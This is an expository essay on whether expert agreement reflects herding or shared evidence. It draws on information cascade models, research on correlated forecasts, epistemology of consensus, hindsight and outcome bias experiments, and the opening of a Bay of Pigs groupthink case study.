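# Telling herding from shared evidence before the outcome is known

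## Herding, shared evidence, and why agreement alone cannot separate them

A group of experts can agree on a forecast or decision and be wrong for several reasons. They may have herded, meaning that they took their views from one another rather than from the evidence, so their agreement looked more solid than it was. They may also have all read the same misleading report or used the same faulty method, or the people who would have disagreed may never have joined. Observers often attribute the error to herding, but an outsider who sees only the shared opinion and the later failure cannot tell which of these happened.

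Economists have worked on the problem since about 1990, mostly with investors in mind. Philosophers of science have approached it by asking when a consensus deserves trust. The problem is hardest when nobody can yet check the answer, as with estimates of the risk from advanced AI.

### Herding and information cascades

Herding, in the narrow sense, is adjusting one's stated view towards what others say or do, beyond what one's own evidence supports. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes an investor as herding if she would have made an investment without knowing other people's decisions, but drops it when she finds that others have declined (or the reverse). Applying this definition requires knowing what she would have done alone, which hardly anyone records.

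Some economists use the word more loosely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a herd as any course of events in which everyone behaves alike from some point on. That includes people who have seen all of each other's evidence and settled on the truth. Under this definition, lasting agreement is always herding, so there is no need to investigate whether it is, and the term does not imply criticism as it does in the narrow sense.

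Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, three other economists published the best-known model of herding, the information cascade, in 1992. *Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) retells Banerjee's example. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 0.51 probability of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, evidence that the others do not see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals favor B and one favors A, but the person whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that signal from the choice. It cancels her own, so A's slight initial advantage decides it, and she goes to A too. Since she would have gone there whatever her signal was, the third person learns nothing from her and faces the same problem. All hundred end up in A, although their combined signals would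 have shown almost for certain that B was better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade occurs when a person who has seen what others chose does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. One of their examples is an academic paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns of this has good reason to lean towards rejection, even if the paper seems decent on reading. Following is reasonable for each person, but it harms those who come later, because choices that ignore private information give them no new evidence.

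People may also follow one another to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled two managers deciding in turn whether to invest. Each manager is either smart and receives an informative signal, or dumb and receives pure noise, but neither knows which type they are. Employers judge the managers by their choices and by how the investment turns out. If smart managers tend to receive the same signal, a second manager who contradicts the first makes it look likelier that both are dumb, so the second manager copies the first and doesn't reveal any contrary evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the mechanism is more general than Scharfstein and Stein thought. It requires the smart managers' signals to be correlated only if the initial odds of success take one exact value. At other odds, the second manager can have reason to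 copy even when the signals are independent.

Concern for reputation can also make people disagree. Vives cites work by Effinger and Polborn (2001) in which the second expert always contradicts the first, because being the only able expert is so valuable. A career motive therefore does not guarantee agreement, and people who disagree may still not be thinking for themselves.

### The other explanations

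The most obvious alternative to herding is shared evidence, meaning facts or arguments that several people have each seen and responded to for themselves. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the resulting similarity in behavior "spurious herding". If interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will sell shares in the same week, and they would have done so even without seeing what others did. Market rules can also create the appearance of herding. Suppose that foreign investors may buy assets in both their own market and the domestic one, while domestic investors may buy only domestic assets. Bad news abroad then leads foreign investors to buy domestic assets from local investors. The trades will look like one herd buying and another selling, though each investor may have decided alone.

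Bikhchandani and Sharma write that separating herding from shared evidence in real data is "easier said than done and may even be impossible". The usual approach is to estimate how much people should have moved in response to public information and to treat any remaining correlation as possible herding. This estimate is only as good as the list of public information it uses, and the remaining correlation could come from cascades, reputation or the way managers are paid. The underlying problem, according to Vives, is that field studies typically have no data on what each person privately knew. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving participants their private signals, and some have produced cascades in the laboratory this way.

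A shared method is a technique or assumption that makes many people's results alike even if none of them look at the others' work. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) quotes an earlier list of reasons why experts' opinions overlap: most experts see roughly the same data, those with similar training use similar methods, and they read and discuss each other's views. Only the last reason allows for herding, and even then a person may be persuaded by an argument rather than by the number of people who accept it.

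Agreement can also come from selection, when people who already hold a view join the group or are invited to it. A society that promotes a policy will be close to unanimous about it at its first meeting, before any member has had a chance to influence another.

### An example with signals that are right 70% of the time

Suppose a group has to judge whether a project will succeed. Success and failure are equally likely at the outset, and each member has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Errors in the signals are independent across members.

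If 101 members vote at once, each using only her own signal, about 70 will usually be right. The majority has roughly a one in 77,000 chance of being wrong.

Now suppose they choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own signal. The first person follows her signal. The second does too, because her signal either agrees with the first choice or balances it, in which case the tie rule applies. The third person can therefore infer both signals from the two choices. If the choices differ, they cancel, and she decides as though she were first. If they match, they outweigh her own signal, so she follows them, and so does everyone after her. This cascade starts as soon as one option leads the other by two choices, whether that happens at the start or after earlier choices have cancelled.

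The chance that it is the wrong cascade comes from taking people in pairs. Both signals in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 0.42 of cases they split, and the process begins again with the next pair. Only the matching pairs settle anything, so the cascade is wrong with probability

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%.

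A cascade usually starts early. After ten people, the chance that none has begun is 0.42⁵, or a little over 1%. People who join after it starts add no evidence, so the agreement of a thousand people rests on the same net lead of two signals as the agreement of three.

Suppose instead that the members have no private signals and never speak to each other. They all read the same report, which is right 70% of the time, and each draws the obvious conclusion from it. They will always agree, and they will all be wrong 30% of the time.

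Selection makes a group even less accurate. If only people whose signal favoured the project join, the group will favour it whether it is good or bad, and will be wrong half the time.

| How the opinions arose | What the votes look like | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes by 101 people | Around 70 to 30 | About 1 in 77,000 |
| Cascade | Nearly unanimous after the first few | 16% |
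| One shared report | Unanimous | 30% |
| Only the favourably disposed join | Unanimous | 50% |

Before the outcome is known, an observer who sees near-unanimity can infer that independent judgement is very unlikely, since independent voters would have split. But near-unanimity gives the observer no reason to favour a cascade, a shared report or a selected membership over the other two, because all three produce it almost every time.

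Learning that the group was wrong helps a little in telling the two apart, and a unanimous error can be evidence against herding. The error was nearly twice as likely under the shared report (30%) as under the cascade (16%), so someone who thought the two equally plausible beforehand should now put about 66% on the shared report. If the group was unanimous from the first choice, that figure rises to 77%, because a cascade produces that kind of error only when the first two signals are both wrong, which happens 9% of the time. Observers who know the outcome seldom reason this way, partly because knowing it affects how they judge the whole process (hindsight bias and outcome bias).

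In a cascade, most members hold evidence they have never revealed, so having a hundred of them write down their private signals before anyone speaks cuts the group's chance of error from 16% to almost nothing. This doesn't help a group relying on one shared report, because all hundred members will write down the same thing.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The comparison assumes that the shared report is only as accurate as a single private signal, but reports that a whole profession reads are often more accurate than one member's hunch. If the report were right 90% of the time, it would mislead everyone only 10% of the time, and a unanimous error would favour the cascade. When the report is right about 84% of the time, a unanimous error favours neither explanation. The example shows that an error need not point to herding, but not that errors generally point to shared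 evidence.

The rule for ties also affects how often cascades are wrong. In the original model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, a person who finds the evidence balanced tosses a coin. The second chooser may then join the first by luck, and the third, who cannot see the coin, follows them anyway. With signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time, much closer to the 30% for the shared report. With weak signals, a cascade is only slightly more accurate than a person deciding alone. When each signal is right 55% of the time, Bikhchandani and Sharma put the chance of a wrong cascade at 43.4%, against 45% for a person deciding alone. Under either tie rule, a cascade is wrong less often than a single signal of the same quality, as long as the signal's accuracy is between 50% and 100%.

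That small advantage disappears if the first person is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Everyone else then defers to her, and the group's choice rests on one signal. A wrong leader is now about as common as a wrong report, so the error no longer favours either explanation. Bikhchandani and colleagues note an old answer to this problem in their survey. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so that the junior judges committed themselves before they knew what the senior ones thought.

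Two other assumptions bear more directly on expert opinion. The first is that people see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If everyone could also see the earlier signals, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would settle on the right answer. The second is that the choice is coarse. A yes-or-no answer can hide a good deal of doubt, while a stated probability shows more of it, since a small change in a person's evidence will usually change the number and the next person can learn from that change. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally do not form when the range of choices is continuous. Banerjee's model is an exception because only an exactly correct choice earns anything.

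Vives reports that wrong herds also disappear when there is no limit on how strong a signal can be, because someone eventually receives contrary evidence strong enough to go against the herd. Vives concludes that "incorrect herds are not a robust phenomenon", but that learning from others remains slow even when the model changes. This is a reason for caution in applying the cascade model to experts who publish numerical forecasts and give their reasons. If such experts herd, each is more likely to shade her forecast towards the others than to ignore her own judgement entirely.

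The most consequential assumption is that private signals are independent. Real experts have partly overlapping sources, so the cascade and the shared report are two ends of a range. Awaya and Krishna (2026), in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, analyzed the cases in between. In their model, each person in the sequence has some chance of drawing on the same source as the person before her and otherwise gets fresh evidence. As the overlap grows, the risk of a wrong herd does not rise steadily from its value for independent signals to its value for a single shared signal.

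Their example again uses signals that are right 70% of the time, but one of the two answers starts with a 60% chance of being correct. A single signal for the favoured answer is now enough to start a herd, and with independent signals the herd is wrong about 22% of the time. As the overlap grows, this risk rises to about 25%, drops, and then keeps rising and dropping, infinitely many times before the signals become identical. By Awaya and Krishna's formula, it approaches 26% as the overlap becomes nearly complete. It reaches 30% only when everyone has exactly the same signal, as with the shared report.

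The drops occur because people in the model understand the overlap. If my predecessors may all have read the same newsletter, three identical choices in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, so I go on using my own evidence for longer. Those behind me can then learn from my choice. At each drop, it starts to take one more identical choice to start a herd. Near these points, more similar evidence produces less similar behaviour for a while. When signals are only slightly more accurate than the starting odds, a wrong herd is less likely with some overlap than with none.

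The order in which people made their choices is not enough to detect herding unless one also knows where they got their information. With independent signals, the model allows only a few patterns of choice. If ten people in a row have picked the initially less likely answer, the eleventh must pick it too. If the signals overlap enough, however, Awaya and Krishna show that rational people could produce any finite sequence of choices, provided that the first person chose the less likely answer. An eleventh person who breaks with ten predecessors may therefore be a contrarian, or may suspect that the ten relied on a single source.

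### What dependence costs, whatever its cause

Someone who only wants to know how much weight to give a group can put the cause aside for a moment. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Averaging cancels the part of the error that differs between experts and leaves the common part untouched. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for *m* independent experts, σ²/*m*, gives the effective number of opinions:

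*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that even modest correlation sharply limits the value of additional opinions. At ρ = 0.2, ten opinions are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five, because the ceiling is 1/ρ. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) concluded in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

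Measured correlations among experts are often far above 0.2. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, forecasting how many pages the magazine would sell, had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu collect figures of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. These are correlations between the judgements themselves, so they should be used with care in a formula that concerns errors. Two good doctors will agree on which patient is sicker, and that agreement is no defect. Still, if errors were correlated at 0.8, the ceiling would be 1.25, meaning that any number of experts would be worth no more than 1.25 independent ones.

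Broomell and Budescu also show that it takes little to produce such figures. In their model, judges look at the same set of cues (test results, past prices), weight them, and add some random error. The judges have no contact with one another. If two judges weight all the cues equally, and the variance of their random error is a quarter of the variance of the error-free judgement, their opinions will correlate at 0.8. Judges who rely on different cues can still agree if the cues are correlated. With two cues and no random error, the opinions of judges who each rely on a different cue will correlate exactly as strongly as the cues do. Correlation between the cues is the central factor in the model.

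For a given correlation, the formula discounts the size of a group by the same amount whether its members copied each other, saw the same evidence or used the same method. A high correlation therefore justifies the discount, but it is a poor reason to accuse the group of herding.

### Whether dependent opinions add any weight

Philosophers have debated whether an expert's claim gains any support when people who depend on her agree with it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller sets out Alvin Goldman's influential answer (2001). Goldman argues that if a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement deserves no more credence than the guru's word. A second person's agreement adds support only to the extent that she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This requires her to reach the belief at least partly independently of the first person.

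Under Bayes' rule, another person's agreement multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability that she agrees if it is true, divided by the probability that she agrees if it is false. For an independent judge who is right 70% of the time, this factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It is exactly 1 for a blind follower, for anyone who joins a cascade after it has started, and for every further reader of the shared report. Goldman's condition therefore treats herding and common evidence alike, and satisfying it requires independent evidence as well as independent judgment.

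The objection to Goldman is that real followers are seldom blind. In *When Experts Disagree*, David Coady (2006) argued that a person who defers may be good at choosing whom to defer to, and if so, her choice is some evidence. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, Jennifer Lackey (2013) argued that people who take a view on trust usually keep monitoring their source and would drop the view if something seemed wrong. If a follower repeats 95% of her source's true claims but only 80% of the false ones, because she catches some of the mistakes, her agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.2. Five such followers, if they check separately, provide about as much evidence as one independent judge.

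This is compatible with Goldman's principle, since a follower who checks is partly independent. The disagreement is about how often people check, which is an empirical question whose answer will vary by field. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, add that even people who have never met can hold dependent opinions because of common causes such as shared evidence. Once one allows for these causes, a larger group may do better without ever approaching certainty, as the ceiling of 1/ρ also implies.

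Miller also objects that Goldman's condition is hard to reconcile with the ordinary belief that experts who deliberate together reach better-supported conclusions than experts kept apart. Nor does it fit well with how large groups of scientists succeed by dividing up the work and relying on one another's results. Miller adds that isolated people may reach the same conclusion for contradictory reasons.

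Aviezer Tucker (2003) moved the test from individuals to groups. Tucker argued that shared knowledge best explains a consensus that is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no subgroup shares some other property (an interest, an ideology, a position of power) that could explain its agreement. Selection is one such property. Miriam Solomon is less trusting of consensus. On her reading of the history of science, different groups have often arrived at the same theory through different biases that happened to favor it, so a diverse consensus may still be an accident.

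Tucker replied with a probability argument. If five subgroups each have their own bias, and each bias gives a 90% chance of reaching the consensus view, the chance that all five reach it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Knowledge would have to be rather poor at producing consensus to do worse than that. Miller finds the reply unsuccessful. One weakness is that multiplying the chances assumes the five biases operate independently, and a common pressure on all five groups would make their agreement much less surprising.

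Miller's own proposal is that we may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it. That means ruling out luck, ruling out circumstances that systematically mislead everyone (a shared bias, or evidence that happens to point the wrong way), and ruling out motives that have nothing to do with truth. As an example of the last, Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which American geneticists presented a united front despite major disagreements about safe doses. Three conditions together are supposed to do the work:

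- **Social calibration.** The parties use the same standards of evidence, the same formalism and the same basic picture of what exists, so that they really are agreeing about one thing. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in different ways meet this condition for the mathematics and its predictions, though not for the interpretations.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** The consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree.
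- **Social diversity.** The people who share the view are socially diverse.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and meeting all of them makes knowledge likely but doesn't guarantee it. Miller returned to the question in *Consensus, Controversy, and Coproduction* (2024), which also discusses how to deal with scientific dissent.

The common standards and common formalism on the list make an agreement genuine, but they also make errors correlated when the standard or the formalism is at fault. The second condition therefore has to be the main safeguard, because a mistake in one method is less likely to survive if quite different methods give the same answer. In the 70% example, the hundred readers of the shared report would fail this condition because they have only one line of evidence. The third condition is more likely to detect selection. Both conditions could miss copying if a varied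 group had several lines of evidence available but still followed whoever spoke first.

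## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of how a group decided

Investigators often have to rely on accounts from members or observers to learn whether people followed whoever spoke first, and most of these accounts were given after the outcome was known. Psychologists have found that telling people their group did well or badly changes how they describe the way it worked, even when the psychologists chose that feedback at random.

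### Members who received random feedback

Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, ran the experiment closest to this question. He published it as a working paper, *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1974), and in a journal the following year. As Collins describes it in *Rosenzweig's The Halo Effect*, groups projected sales and earnings from financial data and then received random feedback. Those given good feedback described their groups as cohesive, motivated and open to change, while those given bad feedback complained of poor communication and motivation.

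Staw criticised a common method in research on organisations. In surveys, successful groups had described themselves as cohesive, and some researchers took this as a sign that cohesion helps groups succeed. But if people infer cohesion from success, their answers would show the same correlation even if cohesion made no difference.

*The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (McElroy, 1979) points out a weakness in the experiment. Staw's students spent only thirty minutes together and had little besides the feedback on which to base their descriptions. Members of an established group might pay less attention to feedback. Downey, Chacko and McElroy (1979) therefore repeated the study with groups that had a shared history. Feedback changed the descriptions as before, and a shared history did not weaken the effect.

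McElroy's own experiment, for a doctoral thesis, tested whether a member's level of involvement mattered. It used 164 students in 41 groups, each with a leader who secretly worked for the experimenter. In each group, two students folded elaborate paper aeroplanes and two watched. Some leaders held a planning discussion, and their groups were to share in the profits. Other leaders simply gave orders, and their groups earned an hourly rate. Each group was then told, at random, that it was among the best or the worst performers. The groups told they were among the best had not done significantly better (3.6 acceptable planes on average, against 3.05).

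Feedback shifted seven of the nine measures. Members who were told their group had succeeded rated one another as abler and more motivated, and the group as more cohesive. They also rated the leader more highly. Because McElroy had told the leaders how to behave, the effect of the feedback can be compared with the effect of the leaders' actual behaviour. Leaders instructed to be considerate scored 30.8 for consideration, against 28.0 for those who gave orders. Feedback made a slightly larger difference, with scores of 30.9 after success and 27.8 after failure. A second scale measured how much the leader organised and directed the work. Leaders who led a discussion and leaders who gave orders scored almost the same on it (26.1 and 26.2), but feedback of success rather than failure raised the score from 24.0 to 28.2. An inquiry that asks members whether a forceful leader steered them could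 easily get answers that reflect the outcome more than the leader's behaviour.

These figures may look more certain than they are, because McElroy gave feedback to whole groups but analysed the members as if they were separate cases. A second analysis, which used 144 of the students and allowed for the grouping, changed the significance level of only four of the 66 results.

If anything, the feedback influenced the students who only watched, and those in the less involved groups, more than it influenced the others. McElroy had expected them to describe events more objectively. Only three of the 18 relevant tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so this is weak evidence that detachment increases the influence of feedback and better evidence that it doesn't reduce it much.

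The two measures most relevant to herding were how well members communicated and how much they disagreed over the task. Feedback made no significant difference to the communication scores (16.7 against 16.2). McElroy dropped the disagreement measure because answers to its two questions were barely consistent. The thesis therefore shows that a false result can change how members describe their leader and colleagues, but not that it changes how much disagreement they remember.

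### Observers who were never in the group

People who judge a failed consensus are usually outsiders. Guzzo, Wagner and colleagues (1986) studied how knowing the outcome affects outsiders' judgements in *Implicit theories and the evaluation of group process and performance*. An implicit theory is an ordinary, unexamined belief about what successful groups are like. Someone who believes that good teams talk openly, and hears that a team did well, may report open talk that she did not see. Researchers call this the performance-cue effect.

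In the earlier studies, the experimenter had always told raters the result, so they may only have been going along with what the experimenter seemed to think. In *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect in Ratings*, Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995) had people observe a work group without being told how well it had performed, then rate both its quality and its behaviour, so the raters had only their own impressions to go on. They concluded that the effect is not an artefact of the experimenter's cues and probably comes from a systematic bias in how people respond.

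The halo effect is a simpler explanation, and it needs no theory of groups. Collins reports that Phil Rosenzweig, in his book on the effect, argues that people who answer nine questions about a company express one general impression in all nine answers. That would explain why so many of McElroy's measures moved together. It also suggests that people will rate a failed group badly on almost any question, including whether its members felt free to disagree.

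### Hindsight bias

The experiments with groups are part of a larger body of work on how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known than it seemed beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events that most of them would not know, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One set of students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Others read the same text with an added sentence saying that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of these students.

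In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the study, people who had read that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. The proportional increase was larger for less likely outcomes, which is worrying for anyone reviewing a surprising failure by experts.

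The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. One of the facts was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People reading a committee's records could easily be affected in a similar way. If the committee's forecast fails, a chairman's early remark in favour of it may look like the moment when the others started deferring to the chairman, whereas people have little reason to notice the remark if the forecast succeeds.

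These results alone do not prove a mistake, because people can learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If she heard of another Gurkha victory, she would be right to raise her estimate. In his second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it. Comparing their answers with those of people who had not known the outcome showed that the students overestimated what they would have foreseen. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known.

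Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, which included the instruction to ignore the outcome, and found the bias in a sample of 890, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without outcome knowledge. Seda and colleagues (2025), who preregistered their study by publishing their plan before collecting data, concluded that the original had low replicability.

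Unlike Chen and colleagues' study, both unsuccessful studies also examined whether symptoms of depression influence the bias. That might have affected who took part or how the sessions ran, but this is only a guess at why the results differ. The entry gives neither a sample size nor an effect size for the two failures, and a non-significant result from a small sample would be compatible with an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, covering areas including medical diagnosis, business start-ups, auditing and court cases. With so much other evidence, it would be hard to argue from two failed replications that the bias does not exist, though they are a reason to doubt that it appears reliably with Fischhoff's materials.

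### Outcome bias

People can judge a decision unfairly even when they don't misjudge how predictable its result was. Outcome bias is rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the decision maker's information was the same. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it by telling raters the odds. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated fifteen medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave the physician 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

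Across all the matched cases, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average than the failed version. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave both versions the same rating in 46%, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Those repeated answers probably made the effect look smaller than it was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication in which each of 692 people saw only one version of the bypass case. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, but these figures were calculated differently, so the ratio between them means little. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations, with a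 margin of error from 0.21 to 1.08.

Baron and Hershey also found that students thought less of a choice between monetary gambles if the rejected option would have paid off. People can likewise think less of a consensus when a lone dissenter turns out to be right. The outcome doesn't change how well the majority reasoned, but people can now compare its conclusion with a better answer that was available at the time.

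### From a bad outcome to a charge of herding

None of this shows directly that failure makes people see herding. In a direct test, raters would read the same record of a discussion, with only the reported result varied, and judge how far the members had conformed or censored themselves. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Examining the symptoms of groupthink and retrospective sensemaking*, a 2006 article by Henningsen and colleagues, is the closest in subject. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for an extreme desire for agreement in a decision-making group.

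Staw's results are also hard to extend to groupthink. On Janis's theory, highly cohesive groups are more prone to groupthink, so a failed group should have been too united. Staw's and McElroy's students instead described failed groups as less cohesive, so knowing that a group failed does not simply make people describe it as united.

The halo effect offers a way around this problem. Most people think of cohesion as good and conformity as bad, so a bad general impression of a group should lower their ratings of its cohesion and raise their ratings of its conformity. Raters who have learned Janis's theory of groupthink might instead report more of both. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. They matter in practice because the people who write about failed committees are more likely than students to have heard of groupthink.

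Hindsight bias can also lead a reviewer to mistake independent errors for herding. Suppose that five analysts worked independently, and that each had a 30% chance of noticing a warning sign. The chance that all five would miss it was 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so this would not be surprising. After the disaster the sign looks obvious, and a reviewer overestimates the chance that a competent analyst would have noticed it, putting it at 60%. On that estimate, the chance of five independent misses is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so she wrongly concludes that the analysts cannot have been independent and looks for someone who misled them.

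Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see how many causes might combine to produce a future event, but tend to look for a single cause once they know the outcome. Surprising outcomes can also increase hindsight bias, provided that people find a coherent story that explains the surprise. Herding is such a story, and it fits almost any unanimous mistake, including that of the hundred people in the 70% example, who had all read the same wrong report.

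Because the symptoms of groupthink don't reliably occur together, a checklist of them constrains a reviewer less than it otherwise would. Aldag and Fuller (1993) argued in *Beyond Fiasco* that the groupthink model lacks consistent empirical support. *Do groupthink symptoms reflect a single social influence process?* reports that members of the same group can have different experiences. Some come to believe the group's view while others merely comply with it, and members of the minority and the majority report different levels of pressure. A reviewer who already knows that the group failed can therefore usually find a member whose account fits groupthink.

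### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

People may be right to take outcomes into account, because if bad processes fail more often than good ones, a failure is some evidence of a bad process. Baron and Hershey accept this, and write that a judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a space-shuttle accident came from a badly made decision. A judge often cannot find out what the decision makers knew, and the decision makers may have reasons to mislead her.

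How strongly a failure suggests herding depends on the ratio of the failure rate among groups that herd to the rate among groups that don't. Suppose that half of all groups herd, and that 40% of those groups go wrong, compared with 20% of the others. A failure then doubles the odds that a group herded, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. With other figures the probability could rise less, or fall, as it did in the 70% example, where a shared report misled people more often than a cascade did. To measure the ratio, someone would have to establish which groups herded without looking at their results, then count the failures among both kinds of group. Inquiries rarely examine decisions that went well, so they provide little of the data needed for this comparison.

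The students in the Staw experiments did not know that their feedback was random. If cohesive groups do perform better, a student who was told that her group had come near the bottom had a reason to think it less cohesive than it had seemed. Her answer may have been sensible, but a researcher would be wrong to treat it as independent evidence of what happened in the group.

With the same figures, an investigator who learns of the failure raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. Members then tell her in interviews that people had been reluctant to speak up. This is new evidence if they noticed the reluctance at the time, but if they inferred it from the failure, she has already counted it. If she treats the inference as new evidence and doubles the odds again, she reaches 80% without having learned anything beyond the failure itself. Ten such interviews would make her nearly certain.

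To separate bias from sensible inference, an experimenter has to remove anything that judges could legitimately learn from the outcome. Baron and Hershey gave judges everything relevant that the decision maker had known, including the odds. The judges could then learn nothing from the patient's death about whether the operation had been worth the risk, so any remaining effect of the outcome was an error. In his second and third experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome for the estimate that someone who didn't know it would give, which he could compare with estimates from people who really didn't know. A comparable study of herding would give raters a complete recording of a discussion, together with what each member privately believed beforehand. The raters would then have no reason to rate the amount of conformity differently for a failure than for a success.

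Roese and Vohs consider hindsight appropriate when it informs present and future action, but an error when people use it to judge what someone should have known in the past. For example, an organisation whose forecasters all missed a crisis may sensibly decide to collect their views separately next time, without concluding that they copied one another.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people to disregard the outcome does little good. Fischhoff's students received that instruction and the outcome still influenced them, and the people in Aiyer and colleagues' study who rejected the use of outcomes used them anyway. McElroy's results also give little reason to expect a detached observer to do better than a participant.

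Considering other explanations works better. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias falls when people have to think of alternative causes for what happened. A reviewer could apply this to a failed consensus by writing down, before she decides that the members herded, how a shared source, a common method or the way members joined could have led to the same mistake. Nobody seems to have tried this exercise on judgements of herding.

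A related method is to show the same judge both outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, each student saw a successful and a failed version of the same decision, and almost half of the pairs received identical ratings. Some students were evidently trying to be consistent, so the method may produce equal scores without changing what anyone thinks. But judges who see both cases at least find it harder to give them unfairly different ratings. An inquiry could similarly mix the records of failed decisions with those of successful ones.

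According to Roese and Vohs, people who encode an earlier estimate more thoroughly recall it more accurately, which reduces hindsight bias. A dated note of what each member thought, written before the outcome is known, also lets a reviewer check later recollections against it.

The most direct way to stop the outcome from influencing ratings of a group's process is to have people rate it without telling them the result. If their ratings still predict failure, the link between process and failure is more believable. This does not remove all bias, as Martell and colleagues' experiment shows, because raters who don't know the result still form an impression of how well the group is doing, and that impression can affect how they describe its behaviour. A confident, orderly meeting may get high marks for open discussion even if no one disagreed. Blind raters would probably do better with narrow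 questions that depend less on a general impression, such as who gave a figure first and who changed theirs afterwards.

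## Consensuses called herding after they failed

Most well-known stories about experts herding come from case studies written after the experts failed. The writer reads the minutes and memoirs, finds people deferring to a leader or keeping quiet, and concludes that this caused the error. The experiments on outcome knowledge suggest that knowing the outcome can affect both the memoirs and how the writer reads them. It therefore helps to separate what people wrote before the failure from what they and others said about it afterwards.

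### The Bay of Pigs and groupthink

On 17 April 1961 a brigade of CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after weeks of meetings with some of the most capable people in the American government.

In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article that introduced the theory, Janis tried to explain how such people could have made such a decision. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. He drew eight symptoms from historical reports of meetings and conversations. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, censor their own doubts and take silence for agreement. Some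 become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

The best evidence of self-censorship concerns Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff. He objected to the plan in a memorandum but said little in the meetings, and in his memoirs he reproached himself for having "kept so silent". Janis adds that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push his objections further.

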